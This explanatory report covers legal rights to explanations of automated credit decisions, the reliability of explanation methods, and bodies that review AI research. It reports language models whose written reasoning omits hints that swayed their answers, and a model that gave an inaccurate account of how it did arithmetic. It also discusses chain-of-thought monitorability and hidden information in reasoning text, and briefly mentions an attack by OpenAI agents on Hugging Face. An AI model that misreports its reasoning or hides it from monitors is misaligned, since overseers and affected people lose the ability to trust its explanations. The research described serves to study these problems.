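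Anyone who invokes Article 86 today therefore relies on a category that has no legal effect yet. In practice, the right probably begins in December 2027, at first only for new or redesigned systems, because the Act exempts most older ones. Older systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

### One refused loan in three jurisdictions

In a hypothetical case, Nora Velden applies to a lender called Castlemere for an 8,000-euro loan to buy a used car. Castlemere's software gives her 56 points, below the 60 she needs, and rejects her application before any employee has looked at it.

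In the EU, her best route is the Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. Unlike the GDPR right, it does not require the decision to be fully automated. The lender must tell her she can ask for human intervention, according to Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II*. She could write to Castlemere: "Explain how your software assessed me and how the result affected your decision. Let me respond, and have a member of staff review both the assessment and the refusal." If an outside credit agency produced the score, she can also ask it for an explanation under the GDPR. Castlemere may still refuse the loan after the review.

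Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, argues that the directive displaces Article 86 for credit, because Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not provide the right. This seems correct for Nora's car loan. But the directive does not cover a sole trader who borrows for her business, so Article 86 could still help her.

Górski also objects to purely technical explanations. A borrower who learns that her age contributed 40 per cent to a refusal still does not know whether the lender may lawfully consider it. He thinks the right should include a legal justification, but the Court of Justice did not go that far. However, the directive limits credit assessments to relevant information about a person's finances, so Nora could ask how the time she has lived at her current address is relevant to hers.

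In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require Castlemere to notify her of the refusal within 30 days of receiving her completed application, without waiting for her to ask. This "adverse-action notice" must either give the specific reasons for the refusal or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. Castlemere cannot just say that her score was too low. The reasons must describe factors it actually considered, but Castlemere need not explain how they counted against her, so "length of residence" is enough.

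The official commentary on Regulation B also lets lenders choose the reasons in different ways. Castlemere could compare Nora's points with those of applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants:

| Factor | Nora's points | Average of applicants who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances | 8 | 15 | 16 |
| Time at current address | 5 | 9 | 7 |
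| Recent credit applications | 9 | 11 | 14 |

Both methods rank card balances first. The first method ranks Nora's time at her address second, because she is four points below the average, while the other ranks recent credit applications second, with a gap of five points. If Castlemere lists two reasons, it can lawfully give either pair, and the pair Nora receives may affect which problem she tries to fix.

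If Castlemere used a credit report, federal law also entitles her to the score, a free copy of the report and the name of the agency that supplied it. She can dispute errors in the report, but these laws do not entitle her to a human review. If Castlemere sends no proper notice, she can sue for her losses and for punitive damages of up to $10,000. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, stated in 2022 that lenders that use complex algorithms are not exempt. The duty does not depend on that guidance because it comes from the statute and Regulation B.

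In South Korea, the Credit Information Act would let Nora demand to know whether Castlemere assessed her automatically, what the result was, which main criteria it applied and broadly what data it used. She could then submit information in her favour, or have wrong data corrected and her score recalculated.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, classifies loan screening as "high-impact" AI. It requires operators to prepare a way of explaining the results, the main criteria and the training data, as far as technically possible. It is unclear whether a bank counts as an operator if it only uses another company's software. A company that ignores a corrective order can be fined up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), but the government has promised a grace period of at least a year.

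The United States is the only place where Nora might get reasons without asking, and even there the notice may just tell her that she can request them. In the EU and South Korea she always has to ask, but she can then learn more and has a better chance of changing the result.

China's Personal Information Protection Law gives people a similar right to an explanation of automated decisions that significantly affect them, and lets them refuse decisions made solely by automated means. India's data protection law provides much less than an explanation. It entitles people to a summary of their data and of the processing, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

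### What businesses, regulators and the public are told

Castlemere can explain only what it understands about its software, which may come from another company. Article 13 of the AI Act requires the supplier to give business users enough information to interpret the output. Like the other high-risk duties, this one starts in December 2027 for uses such as credit and in August 2028 for AI in products. A European standard to support it, prEN 18229-1, is still in draft. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard as covering transparency, human oversight and logging. Until Article 13 applies, a lender that wants this information has to negotiate for it in the contract.

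Regulators can demand more than customers can. The Digital Omnibus lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, obtain a system's documentation through the national AI regulator. The EU's AI Office, which supervises some systems directly, can fine a company for misleading answers. If a company doesn't comply with a formal information request, the Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover until it does. National supervision is less advanced. Only a few member states had notified the Commission of their contact points for the Act in summer 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

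Under China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, services that can influence public opinion must file details of their algorithms and a self-assessment with the internet regulator. Every provider must publish the basic principles, purpose and main workings of its recommendation system, and let users switch off recommendations based on their personal characteristics. A shopper can therefore learn that an app ranks products by past purchases, but not why it showed her a particular pair of shoes.

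The duties to the public in EU AI law mostly concern disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, chatbot providers have had to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, whatever the system's risk class (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). Providers of systems that generate images, sound, video or text must also mark the output as artificial. Those whose systems were already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to do so.

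### The Council of Europe's convention

In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention for signature. The convention is the first binding international treaty on AI. Under it, people whose human rights an AI system significantly affects should get enough information to contest decisions the system made or substantially informed, and should have somewhere to complain.

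The Council of Europe's AI convention does not bind anyone yet. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, the UK, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified. The convention needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, and the EU is not a member. Even if the four ratifications it still needed had come in December 2026, the convention could not have entered into force before 1 April 2027.

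Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) suggests that governments may be slow to ratify the treaty because they need parliamentary approval or new national laws, or because ratification would start a conference of the parties that monitors how they apply it. The conference could not impose sanctions. Each party chooses how to deal with private companies. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles to them directly, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". The EU will rely on the AI Act, so the treaty would probably give European borrowers little that they don't already have or expect.

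### Whether a system can fail the standards

Three published international standards can help a company explain its AI system well, but an auditor could fail a system under only one of them.

ISO/IEC TS 6254, a 2025 technical specification on explainability, describes what groups such as developers and end users may want from an explanation, and the methods that could provide it. A lender can use the specification to choose a method, but it does not set a minimum level of explainability for systems.

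ISO/IEC 12792, also from 2025, is a full international standard, but it is a taxonomy of transparency. It defines categories of information that people might need about an AI system. A hospital and its supplier could use it to agree on what "information about training data" means in their contract, but they would still have to decide what the supplier must disclose.

IEEE 7001, published in 2021, defines measurable levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for five groups: users, the general public, certifiers, accident investigators, and experts in legal proceedings. At one of the middle levels for users, a robot must be able to answer questions such as "why did you just do that?" But whoever specifies the system chooses the level it has to meet, so a manufacturer can choose a low one and still comply.

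All three are voluntary. prEN 18229-1 could matter more in Europe, because a system that meets it would get the presumption of conformity once the Commission has cited the final version.

### Frontier models and their internal reasoning

No binding rule appears to require a developer to explain the internal reasoning of a frontier model. The AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from high-risk systems, as Nannini and colleagues explain, and Articles 13 and 86 apply only to high-risk systems. Developers of the most capable models must test them and reduce serious risks, but they don't have to show what happened inside a model when it gave a harmful answer. California's SB-53 and the Korean act also require large developers to manage or report risks, but not to give this kind of explanation.

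The requirements are different when someone uses the same model to make decisions about people. If Castlemere let a frontier model refuse loans automatically, it would have to explain to Nora the procedure actually applied, and the Court of Justice held that complexity does not remove this duty. A lender that cannot find out how the model reached its result would seem to need a different model for loan decisions. Nannini and colleagues similarly argue that an AI agent in a high-risk use cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour changes over time in ways the provider cannot trace.

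### How often people use these rights

Nobody seems to publish how many people ask for an explanation of an automated decision, how many receive one, or how many then get the decision changed. Seven years after the GDPR's provisions began to apply, *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* concludes that their practical effect "remains to be seen".

Court cases show that people can win explanations of automated decisions, but they are a poor guide to how often people ask for them. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber and Ola to explain certain automated decisions to drivers, who had the support of a drivers' union. Few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for as long as CK did. She had an enforceable Austrian judgment in October 2019, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce it because it thought the agency had already told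 her enough. The Court of Justice answered the Austrian court's questions more than five years after that judgment, and the case then had to go back to Vienna.

The American system depends less on applicants' persistence, because lenders must send notices to everyone they refuse. Many mortgage lenders also report why they refuse applicants to the federal government, which publishes the data. Researchers can therefore see which reasons lenders give, but not how many applicants understood or acted on them.

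European regulators could collect better figures now that the Consumer Credit Directive applies. Each lender could report how many automated refusals it issued, how many applicants asked for an explanation or a review, and how many reviews changed the result. Suppose 10,000 refusals led to 40 reviews, and staff reversed 20 of them. The share of wrong decisions among all refusals may be lower than half, since people with a strong case are more likely to complain, but a regulator would have good reason to examine a sample of the 9,960 refusals that were not reviewed.

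## Whether current explanation methods can meet those requirements

If more refused applicants asked for explanations, lenders would still have to produce accurate ones. With a points system, an employee can read the reasons off a table. A model that combines dozens of facts in ways nobody can follow needs a separate method to explain it. Lenders can usually use current methods to tell an applicant something true about such a model, but these methods cannot reliably show why a language model gave a particular answer.

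### How feature attribution divides up a prediction

The standard way to explain a model that works on tables of data is feature attribution, which assigns each input ("feature") a share of the prediction. The shares are usually based on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from a game among its players.

Suppose Castlemere, the lender that refused Nora Velden, replaces its points system with a model that predicts the risk of default from income and debt. The model puts Nora's risk at 0.90, and Castlemere refuses anyone above 0.80. To see what each fact contributed, Castlemere "removes" it by substituting other applicants' values and averaging the model's predictions. The results depend on which applicants it uses.

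| What the model knows about Nora | Risk, using all applicants | Risk, using applicants with large debts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Income only | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Debt only | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The Shapley value of feature *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of features and v(S) is the average prediction when the model knows only the features in the set S. The sum covers every set S that leaves out *i*. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when feature *i* joins the set, and the first is the weight of that change. With two features, each weight is ½. Using all applicants, this gives:

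Income: ½ × (0.60 − 0.50) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.70) = 0.15

Debt: ½ × (0.70 − 0.50) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.60) = 0.25

The two contributions add up to 0.40, the gap between Nora's risk and the average risk of 0.50. Castlemere would tell her that debt was the main reason.

When Nora is compared with applicants who have large debts, income still receives 0.15, but debt receives only 0.05 because everyone in the comparison group has a lot of it. Income is now the main reason for the refusal, although the model, Nora's data and the decision are the same.

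Both calculations are correct answers to different questions. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) argues that the question should determine the comparison group. Nora presumably wants to know why others got a loan and she didn't, which suggests comparing her with accepted applicants.

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) argues that the Shapley value has many versions with very different results. Supporters often cite a proof that the Shapley value is the only method with certain desirable properties, but the paper argues that the proof does not single out one explanation because the versions differ. Some versions assign a contribution to a feature that the model never uses. If Castlemere's model ignored postcodes, but people in Nora's postcode tended to have low incomes, such a version could still list her postcode as a reason.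 Listing it would not satisfy the EU or US rules, which concern what the lender actually applied or considered.

### Different runs and methods, different reasons

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a prediction for every combination of features, and 20 features have more than a million combinations. SHAP, a widely used set of tools for estimating these values, therefore works from samples, so chance affects the result.

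Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much SHAP explanations of the same prediction vary. They explained each prediction five times, each time comparing it with a different sample of 100 people. For one neural network on a large credit dataset, the leading feature differed in 42.9 per cent of pairs of runs. A better sampling method reduced this to 32 per cent. On two smaller datasets, one about credit and one about diabetes, the feature that led on average kept first place about 96 to 97 per cent of the time. The reasons could vary even for high-confidence predictions, so a lender has to check each model for this problem.

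The check seems to take little computing time. Hwang and colleagues give a time for one example, in which 9,000 explanations took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds each. At that rate, five runs per refused applicant would take less than a minute. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the spread of results instead of a single run. An applicant has little need for a statistical distribution, but if two reasons change order between runs, the lender could tell her that they mattered about equally.

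Switching explanation methods can also change the reasons given for a model's output. Krishna, Han and colleagues compared six methods on criminal records, credit data, news articles and photographs in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the most important words. On photographs, two popular methods agreed closely. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had come across such disagreements at work. In a second study, in 86 per cent of responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. Practice may have improved since 2022.

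*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defends the methods on the grounds that many of them calculate different quantities and so need not agree. A disagreement reveals a fault only if both methods explain the same output using the same comparison group and sampling procedure. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but Nora receives one list of reasons and cannot tell which quantity it reports. A lender could also try several methods and send her the list that makes the lender look least bad.

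### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have led to a different decision, for example, "Had your debt been 3,000 euros lower, we would have approved the loan." *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) notes that this kind of explanation explains the decision, whereas feature attribution explains the score. The Court of Justice suggested a similar kind of explanation for credit agencies.

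Counterfactuals are easy to check. A regulator with access to the model can lower Nora's debt in the input by 3,000 euros, keep everything else the same and see whether her predicted risk falls to 0.80 or below. Feature attributions are harder to check because, as Krishna and colleagues note, there is usually no known correct answer to compare them with.

A true counterfactual can still be bad advice. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) lists several conditions for relying on one. The change must correspond to something the person can do. If Nora repays the 3,000 euros from her savings, and the model also uses savings as an input, Castlemere may refuse her again because her savings have fallen. The model must stay the same until she reapplies. Going further in the same direction must also keep helping. If the model counts very low debt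 as a sign of inexperience with credit, Castlemere might approve her after she repays 3,000 euros but not after she repays 6,000.

Most refusals have several true counterfactuals. Castlemere might also have approved the loan if Nora had earned 400 euros more a month, and Castlemere can choose which of the two counterfactuals to mention. *The Hidden Assumptions* warns that this choice gives decision-makers unchecked power.

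### Whether explanations improve decisions

Explanations are also supposed to help the employees who review an AI system's output. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. Participants saw the model's risk score and decided whether a case was risky. Some cases had no explanation, and others had one of eight versions of the Shapley value, shown as a bar chart and written reasons.

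None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest gain or loss. Three versions raised the odds of a participant reporting greater confidence by between 49 and 58 per cent. Greater confidence without a reliable gain in accuracy is dangerous, because a confident reviewer is less likely to question a wrong score. Most of the researchers work at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, but this result does little to help its sales.

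The version that scored best on one standard test of faithfulness was also the one participants found most confusing. A lender whose explanations must be both accurate and understandable therefore can't assume that a good score on one means a good score on the other.

Earlier experiments had similar results. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that seeing an AI prediction made people's decisions more accurate, but that adding an explanation made no significant difference. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of such experiments, reports that explanations can make decisions worse when the AI is wrong.

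These results weaken the case for relying on explanations to make human review effective. They are much less informative about explanations for applicants, because no participant was trying to correct an error in her own file. Nora knows whether she owes 7,000 euros, while a fraud analyst usually lacks such knowledge about a stranger's account.

### What a language model's stated reasons are worth

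A language model can assess a loan application and write a plausible reason for its answer, but that reason may not be faithful to how the model reached the answer. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people more text to examine, and researchers have tested how faithful that text is.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 such models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without help and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the answer in a written hint. The model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases overall, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. The rate was 35.5 per cent when the hint claimed that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation.

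In a rougher count of keywords, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. A lender that wants to check a model's reasons therefore needs the full reasoning, which it may not be able to get. *Beyond Training* (2026) found in May that OpenAI gave customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, and that some of Anthropic's models left the reasoning out by default.

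Young's percentages depend heavily on the scoring method. A second, more generous method gave 82.6 per cent overall. For the professor hint, the two methods gave 53.9 and 97.3 per cent. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, and that a text can mention a hint that had no influence. Exam questions with planted hints also differ considerably from loan applications. But even at 82.6 per cent, the reasoning left out a known influence in about one case in six.

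Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, explain that hints only catch a model that settles on an answer and then writes a justification. A model may also need to write something to reach its answer, even though the words do not describe the computation. Testers can detect this by altering or deleting steps and checking whether the answer changes. The exact wording may also carry hidden information, in which case performance should drop when testers rephrase the text. Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer reports a full set of these tests. They also note that OpenAI reported lower monitorability for a model it released in 2026, meaning that overseers can learn less from its written reasoning.

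A model may not need to write down its reasoning for a simple decision. *Think Fast* (Gould and Ward, 2026) estimates that GPT-5.5, without written reasoning, succeeds half the time on tasks that take people just over three minutes. Some routine loan checks are probably no harder than those tasks.

Lenders can at least test counterfactuals from a language model the same way as those from a credit model. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) runs this test by asking a model what change would have altered its answer, making that change and checking whether the answer flips.

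### What researchers can recover from inside a model

Interpretability researchers try to avoid relying on unreliable text by studying the numbers inside a model. One tool is a probe, a small program that predicts a property from those numbers. Young cites research on whether probes can detect information about an answer's correctness that the written reasoning omits. But a probe cannot show by itself that the model used that information. To test that, researchers have to change the numbers and see whether the output changes.

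Current explanation methods can sometimes recover a whole mechanism. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Because they had traced the internal steps, they could show that this plausible explanation was unfaithful.

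However, they got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even short prompts could take hours of work, and a loan file is much longer. In November 2026, Davies and Bearman still treated written reasoning as a source of insight that other methods had not yet matched. A lender therefore cannot rely on interpretability for a complete account of one refusal, but a regulator might use it to investigate a specific suspicion, such as that a model infers an applicant's ethnicity from her name.

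### Simple models and outcome tests

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should stop explaining complex models in high-stakes decisions and use simple ones instead. An explanation simpler than the model must be wrong in some cases, since otherwise it could replace the model. She also disputed that complex models are much more accurate when the data are well structured, as credit files usually are.

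Krishna and colleagues reply that complex models are often more accurate, which also matters to applicants. If a simple model wrongly refuses 300 of 10,000 people and a complex one wrongly refuses 200, then choosing the simple model to give everyone clearer reasons means wrongly refusing 100 more people. A simple model also doesn't settle which comparison group to use, and Castlemere's points system produced two different lists of reasons for Nora. Krishna and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people became worse at noticing a model's mistakes when it was supposedly easy to interpret.

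Even so, Nora could check a simple model's whole calculation herself, which no explanation of a complex model allows. It seems reasonable to expect a lender to prove that a complex model makes noticeably fewer mistakes before using one. But there may be no simple model that reads X-rays or long documents well.

Another view is that it matters more to test a system's results than to explain them. The philosopher Alex John London argued this for medicine in 2019, noting that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked. Similarly, a regulator doesn't need to understand a lender's model to measure whether it refuses women more often than equally qualified men. Outcome tests are better than individual explanations at finding such patterns, because each refusal may look reasonable on its own.

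But outcome tests can't help Nora if Castlemere's software has confused her debts with someone else's. A test might show that 200 of 10,000 decisions were wrong without showing whether hers was one of them. Lenders also rarely find out whether the people they refused would have repaid, so they can't measure wrongful refusals well. Applicants therefore need explanations, even if regulators learn more from outcomes.

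### What a testable standard would have to specify

A lender that uses a points system can already give accurate reasons for its decisions. A lender that uses a complex credit model can probably meet the US duty to give specific reasons, provided it lists only features the model uses and checks that they are stable. EU law requires the lender to describe the procedure it "actually applied". To do that, it should add a counterfactual it has tested on the model, though no court seems to have ruled on whether that is enough.

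A lender that lets a language model decide alone cannot currently show that the stated reasons are the real ones. It could instead use the language model only to extract income and debts from documents, and have a simple model make the decision. Telling people that AI is involved doesn't require any of these explanation methods.

The published explainability standards mostly describe options. For an auditor to be able to fail Castlemere's model, a standard would need requirements such as those below. The figures are only examples.

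| What to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and output | The exact version, and whether the explanation concerns the score or the refusal |
| Comparison group | Applicants accepted in the past 12 months |
| Permitted reasons | Only features that the model uses |
| Stability | The same main reason in at least 19 of 20 runs; otherwise, present the leading reasons as equal |
| Check against the model | Make the changes described in 500 refusal letters; at least 490 decisions must flip |
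| Language models | Tests with planted hints, altered steps and rephrased reasoning, each with a pass mark and access to the full text |
| Understanding | Most applicants in a trial can identify a wrong fact that they should dispute |

Engineers can work out most of these figures by experiment, but not the comparison group, which depends on what a refused applicant is entitled to know. US rules leave that choice to the lender. A regulator could instead choose the comparison group for all lenders, so that two applicants with the same data, assessed by the same model, would at least get the same reason.

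## Who reviews AI research and its evidence today

Reviewers of AI research can intervene before a system makes any decisions, and sometimes before anyone has built it. International panels, university ethics boards, conferences, funders, AI companies and a few non-profits already do some of this reviewing. Most can only advise. The rest can usually block a grant, a publication or a product release, but the research can often continue without it.

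### Panels that assess published evidence

Governments at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. It reviews what researchers have established about the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI and how to reduce those risks, but makes no policy recommendations. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute. Some 30 countries, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN, nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the writers decide what to publish. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026, with two shorter updates in between.

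The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader membership and a more formal mandate. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, in the same resolution as the Global Dialogue, and asked it for an annual summary of existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. The panel must make the summary relevant to policy without telling governments what to do. After an open call, the Secretary-General proposed 40 members, no more than two from any one country or institution. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. They serve for three years, independently of any government or company.

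The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first findings in its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. The report's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. According to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) reports that the panel also found more than 40 governance frameworks and ethical guidelines, but that people rarely test whether they work.

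The panel recognises that governments need evidence before they act, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late, according to the press release quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The problem is worse for a panel that summarises existing research, because AI companies keep much of the most useful evidence to themselves and the panel cannot make them share it.

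McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, objects to the panel's claim to be non-political. He argues that how poorer countries should build computing capacity and attract investment is a political question, however carefully the panel weighs the evidence. The objection is reasonable for questions like this, where the answer depends on who should benefit, but weaker for findings such as how often attackers get past a model's safeguards, which researchers can measure whatever their politics.

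The obvious model for both bodies is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has 195 member governments. For its last assessment of the physical science, 234 authors reviewed more than 14,000 references. The assessment came out in 2021, eight years after the previous one. Government delegates must agree on every sentence of the summary for policymakers. This is slow and tends to make the wording cautious, but a government that has approved the summary cannot easily dispute the science later.

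Neither AI panel needs governments to approve its text, and both work much faster. The UN panel published its first report less than five months after its members were appointed. That is still slow compared with the pace of AI, and OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face ten days after the report came out. The panel therefore also plans short briefs on fast-moving subjects. Its next annual report is due for the Dialogue's meeting in New York in May 2027. Line-by-line approval would add months and give the United States or China a chance to remove sentences it didn't like. But without that approval, the US government can ignore a report it never accepted, from a panel whose members it voted against.

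### University ethics boards

A university ethics board can stop a project before it starts. In the United States, the university's management cannot overrule the board's refusal. This power comes from a federal regulation, the Common Rule, which applies to research on human subjects that the government conducts or funds, though many universities apply it more widely. A human subject is a living person whom researchers interact with or whose identifiable private information they use.

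Much AI research has no human subjects in this sense. A team that trains a model on public web pages, or tests whether an AI agent will deceive its supervisors, may never need to consult the board. A private company that uses its own money usually falls outside the Common Rule.

Even when a project does have human subjects, the board concentrates on the risks to them. Suppose researchers pay 60 volunteers to test whether a chatbot helps beginners carry out laboratory steps useful for growing a virus. The board would look at the volunteers' safety, consent and privacy. It would not normally ask whether the chatbot or the published results might later help a terrorist, because under the Common Rule boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying new knowledge. This limit exists because a few professors cannot predict how people will use a discovery, and a board that tried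 might block research because it disliked the political consequences. But the limit also excludes most of what worries people about frontier AI from the board's review.

Some ethics boards cannot block a study. In 2024 and 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly used AI to write more than 1,000 comments in an online debating forum to test whether the comments changed people's minds. The faculty's ethics committee had called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to follow the forum's rules, which prohibited undisclosed AI comments. Its advice wasn't binding, and the study went ahead. After users complained, the university announced stricter reviews and the researchers decided not to publish.

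### Conferences and funders

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, introduced ethics review in 2020. Ordinary reviewers flag papers that raise ethical concerns, ethics reviewers give advice, and the programme chairs decide. The organisers reported rejecting four of about 9,500 submissions on ethical grounds that year. In 2021, reviewers flagged roughly 3 per cent of submissions for further review. The review takes place after the researchers have finished the work, and they can post a rejected paper online the same day. It may still influence what they do next, since a NeurIPS paper helps an academic career, but it does not constrain companies that prefer to keep their results secret.

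Funders have more influence because they can review a project before paying for it. At Stanford University, the Ethics and Society Review asks applicants for certain grants to describe how their project could harm society and what they will do about it. A panel of academics from several disciplines discusses the answers with the applicants, who receive no money until they complete the process. The review covers some risks that the Common Rule leaves out.

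In its first year working with an AI grant programme, the Stanford panel reviewed 41 proposals and eventually cleared all of them. Michael Bernstein and the other academics who designed the process reported in 2021 that 58 per cent of the researchers they surveyed thought it had influenced the design of their project. The sample was small, so the true share could be anywhere from 37 to 77 per cent, and researchers who hoped for another grant had some reason to answer favourably. The panel may have cleared every proposal because it improved the weak ones until they were acceptable, or because it was too lenient.

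The European Union does something similar across borders. Applicants to its research programme, Horizon Europe, complete an ethics self-assessment that includes questions about AI. Independent experts then screen the proposals in line for funding and look more closely at serious cases. They can clear a project, clear it on conditions that become part of the grant contract, or refuse clearance. The Commission can check later and end the grant if the researchers break the conditions. If a Spanish university, a British company and a Canadian hospital apply together, one ethics decision covers the whole project.

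Counts of the AI projects that this process has changed or refused are hard to find, so its effect on AI research is unclear. It covers only applicants for EU funding. If the experts refuse clearance, the three partners can look for a private investor and do the same research without the review.

### Safety committees inside companies

AI companies review their own projects, and their committees can see plans that no outsider sees. OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in 2024. The committee consists of board members and can delay a model's release. In 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California examined OpenAI's plan to restructure and secured commitments under which the committee can require safeguards and halt a release. OpenAI doesn't publish how many releases the committee has examined, changed or stopped.

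A committee also can't review a project it doesn't know about. In 2022, when Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint board to approve releases, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. Microsoft confirmed this only in 2024, after a former OpenAI employee described it publicly.

Companies have sometimes asked a competitor to look for faults they had missed. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published the results of safety tests on the other's models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. A competitor has the necessary expertise and no reason to be lenient. But the two companies tested only models that were already public, so the tests could not have prevented their release.

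### What outside reviewers found at Anthropic

The non-profit METR, which evaluates frontier models, has had deeper access to the leading companies. In a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for this work, though the companies give it access and free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

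Anthropic publishes risk reports on its own models, and METR has twice reviewed the section on AI that speeds up AI research. In May, METR (2026) judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk.

For the second review, METR had access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed employees. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises METR's main finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research,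 but considered this figure very uncertain too.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed a threshold Anthropic meant as an early warning. According to KSL, METR also concluded that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration. An ordinary reader of that version could not have discovered this, which is a strong argument for giving outsiders access.

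According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgment of it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. This argument is reasonable, but it would justify hiding almost any evidence about why a developer is speeding up. METR was still free to publish its highest-level conclusions and to disclose that redactions had affected them.

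### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place outside evaluators inside the company, with the right to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised evaluators "employee-like access". (McCandlish described METR's work on acceleration as separate from this programme, because it had started earlier.)

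The companies then negotiated for more control than those promises suggested. Two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said both were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports.

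On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give METR employee-like access. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: METR and the research organisations Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the two arrangements with the most published detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
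|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
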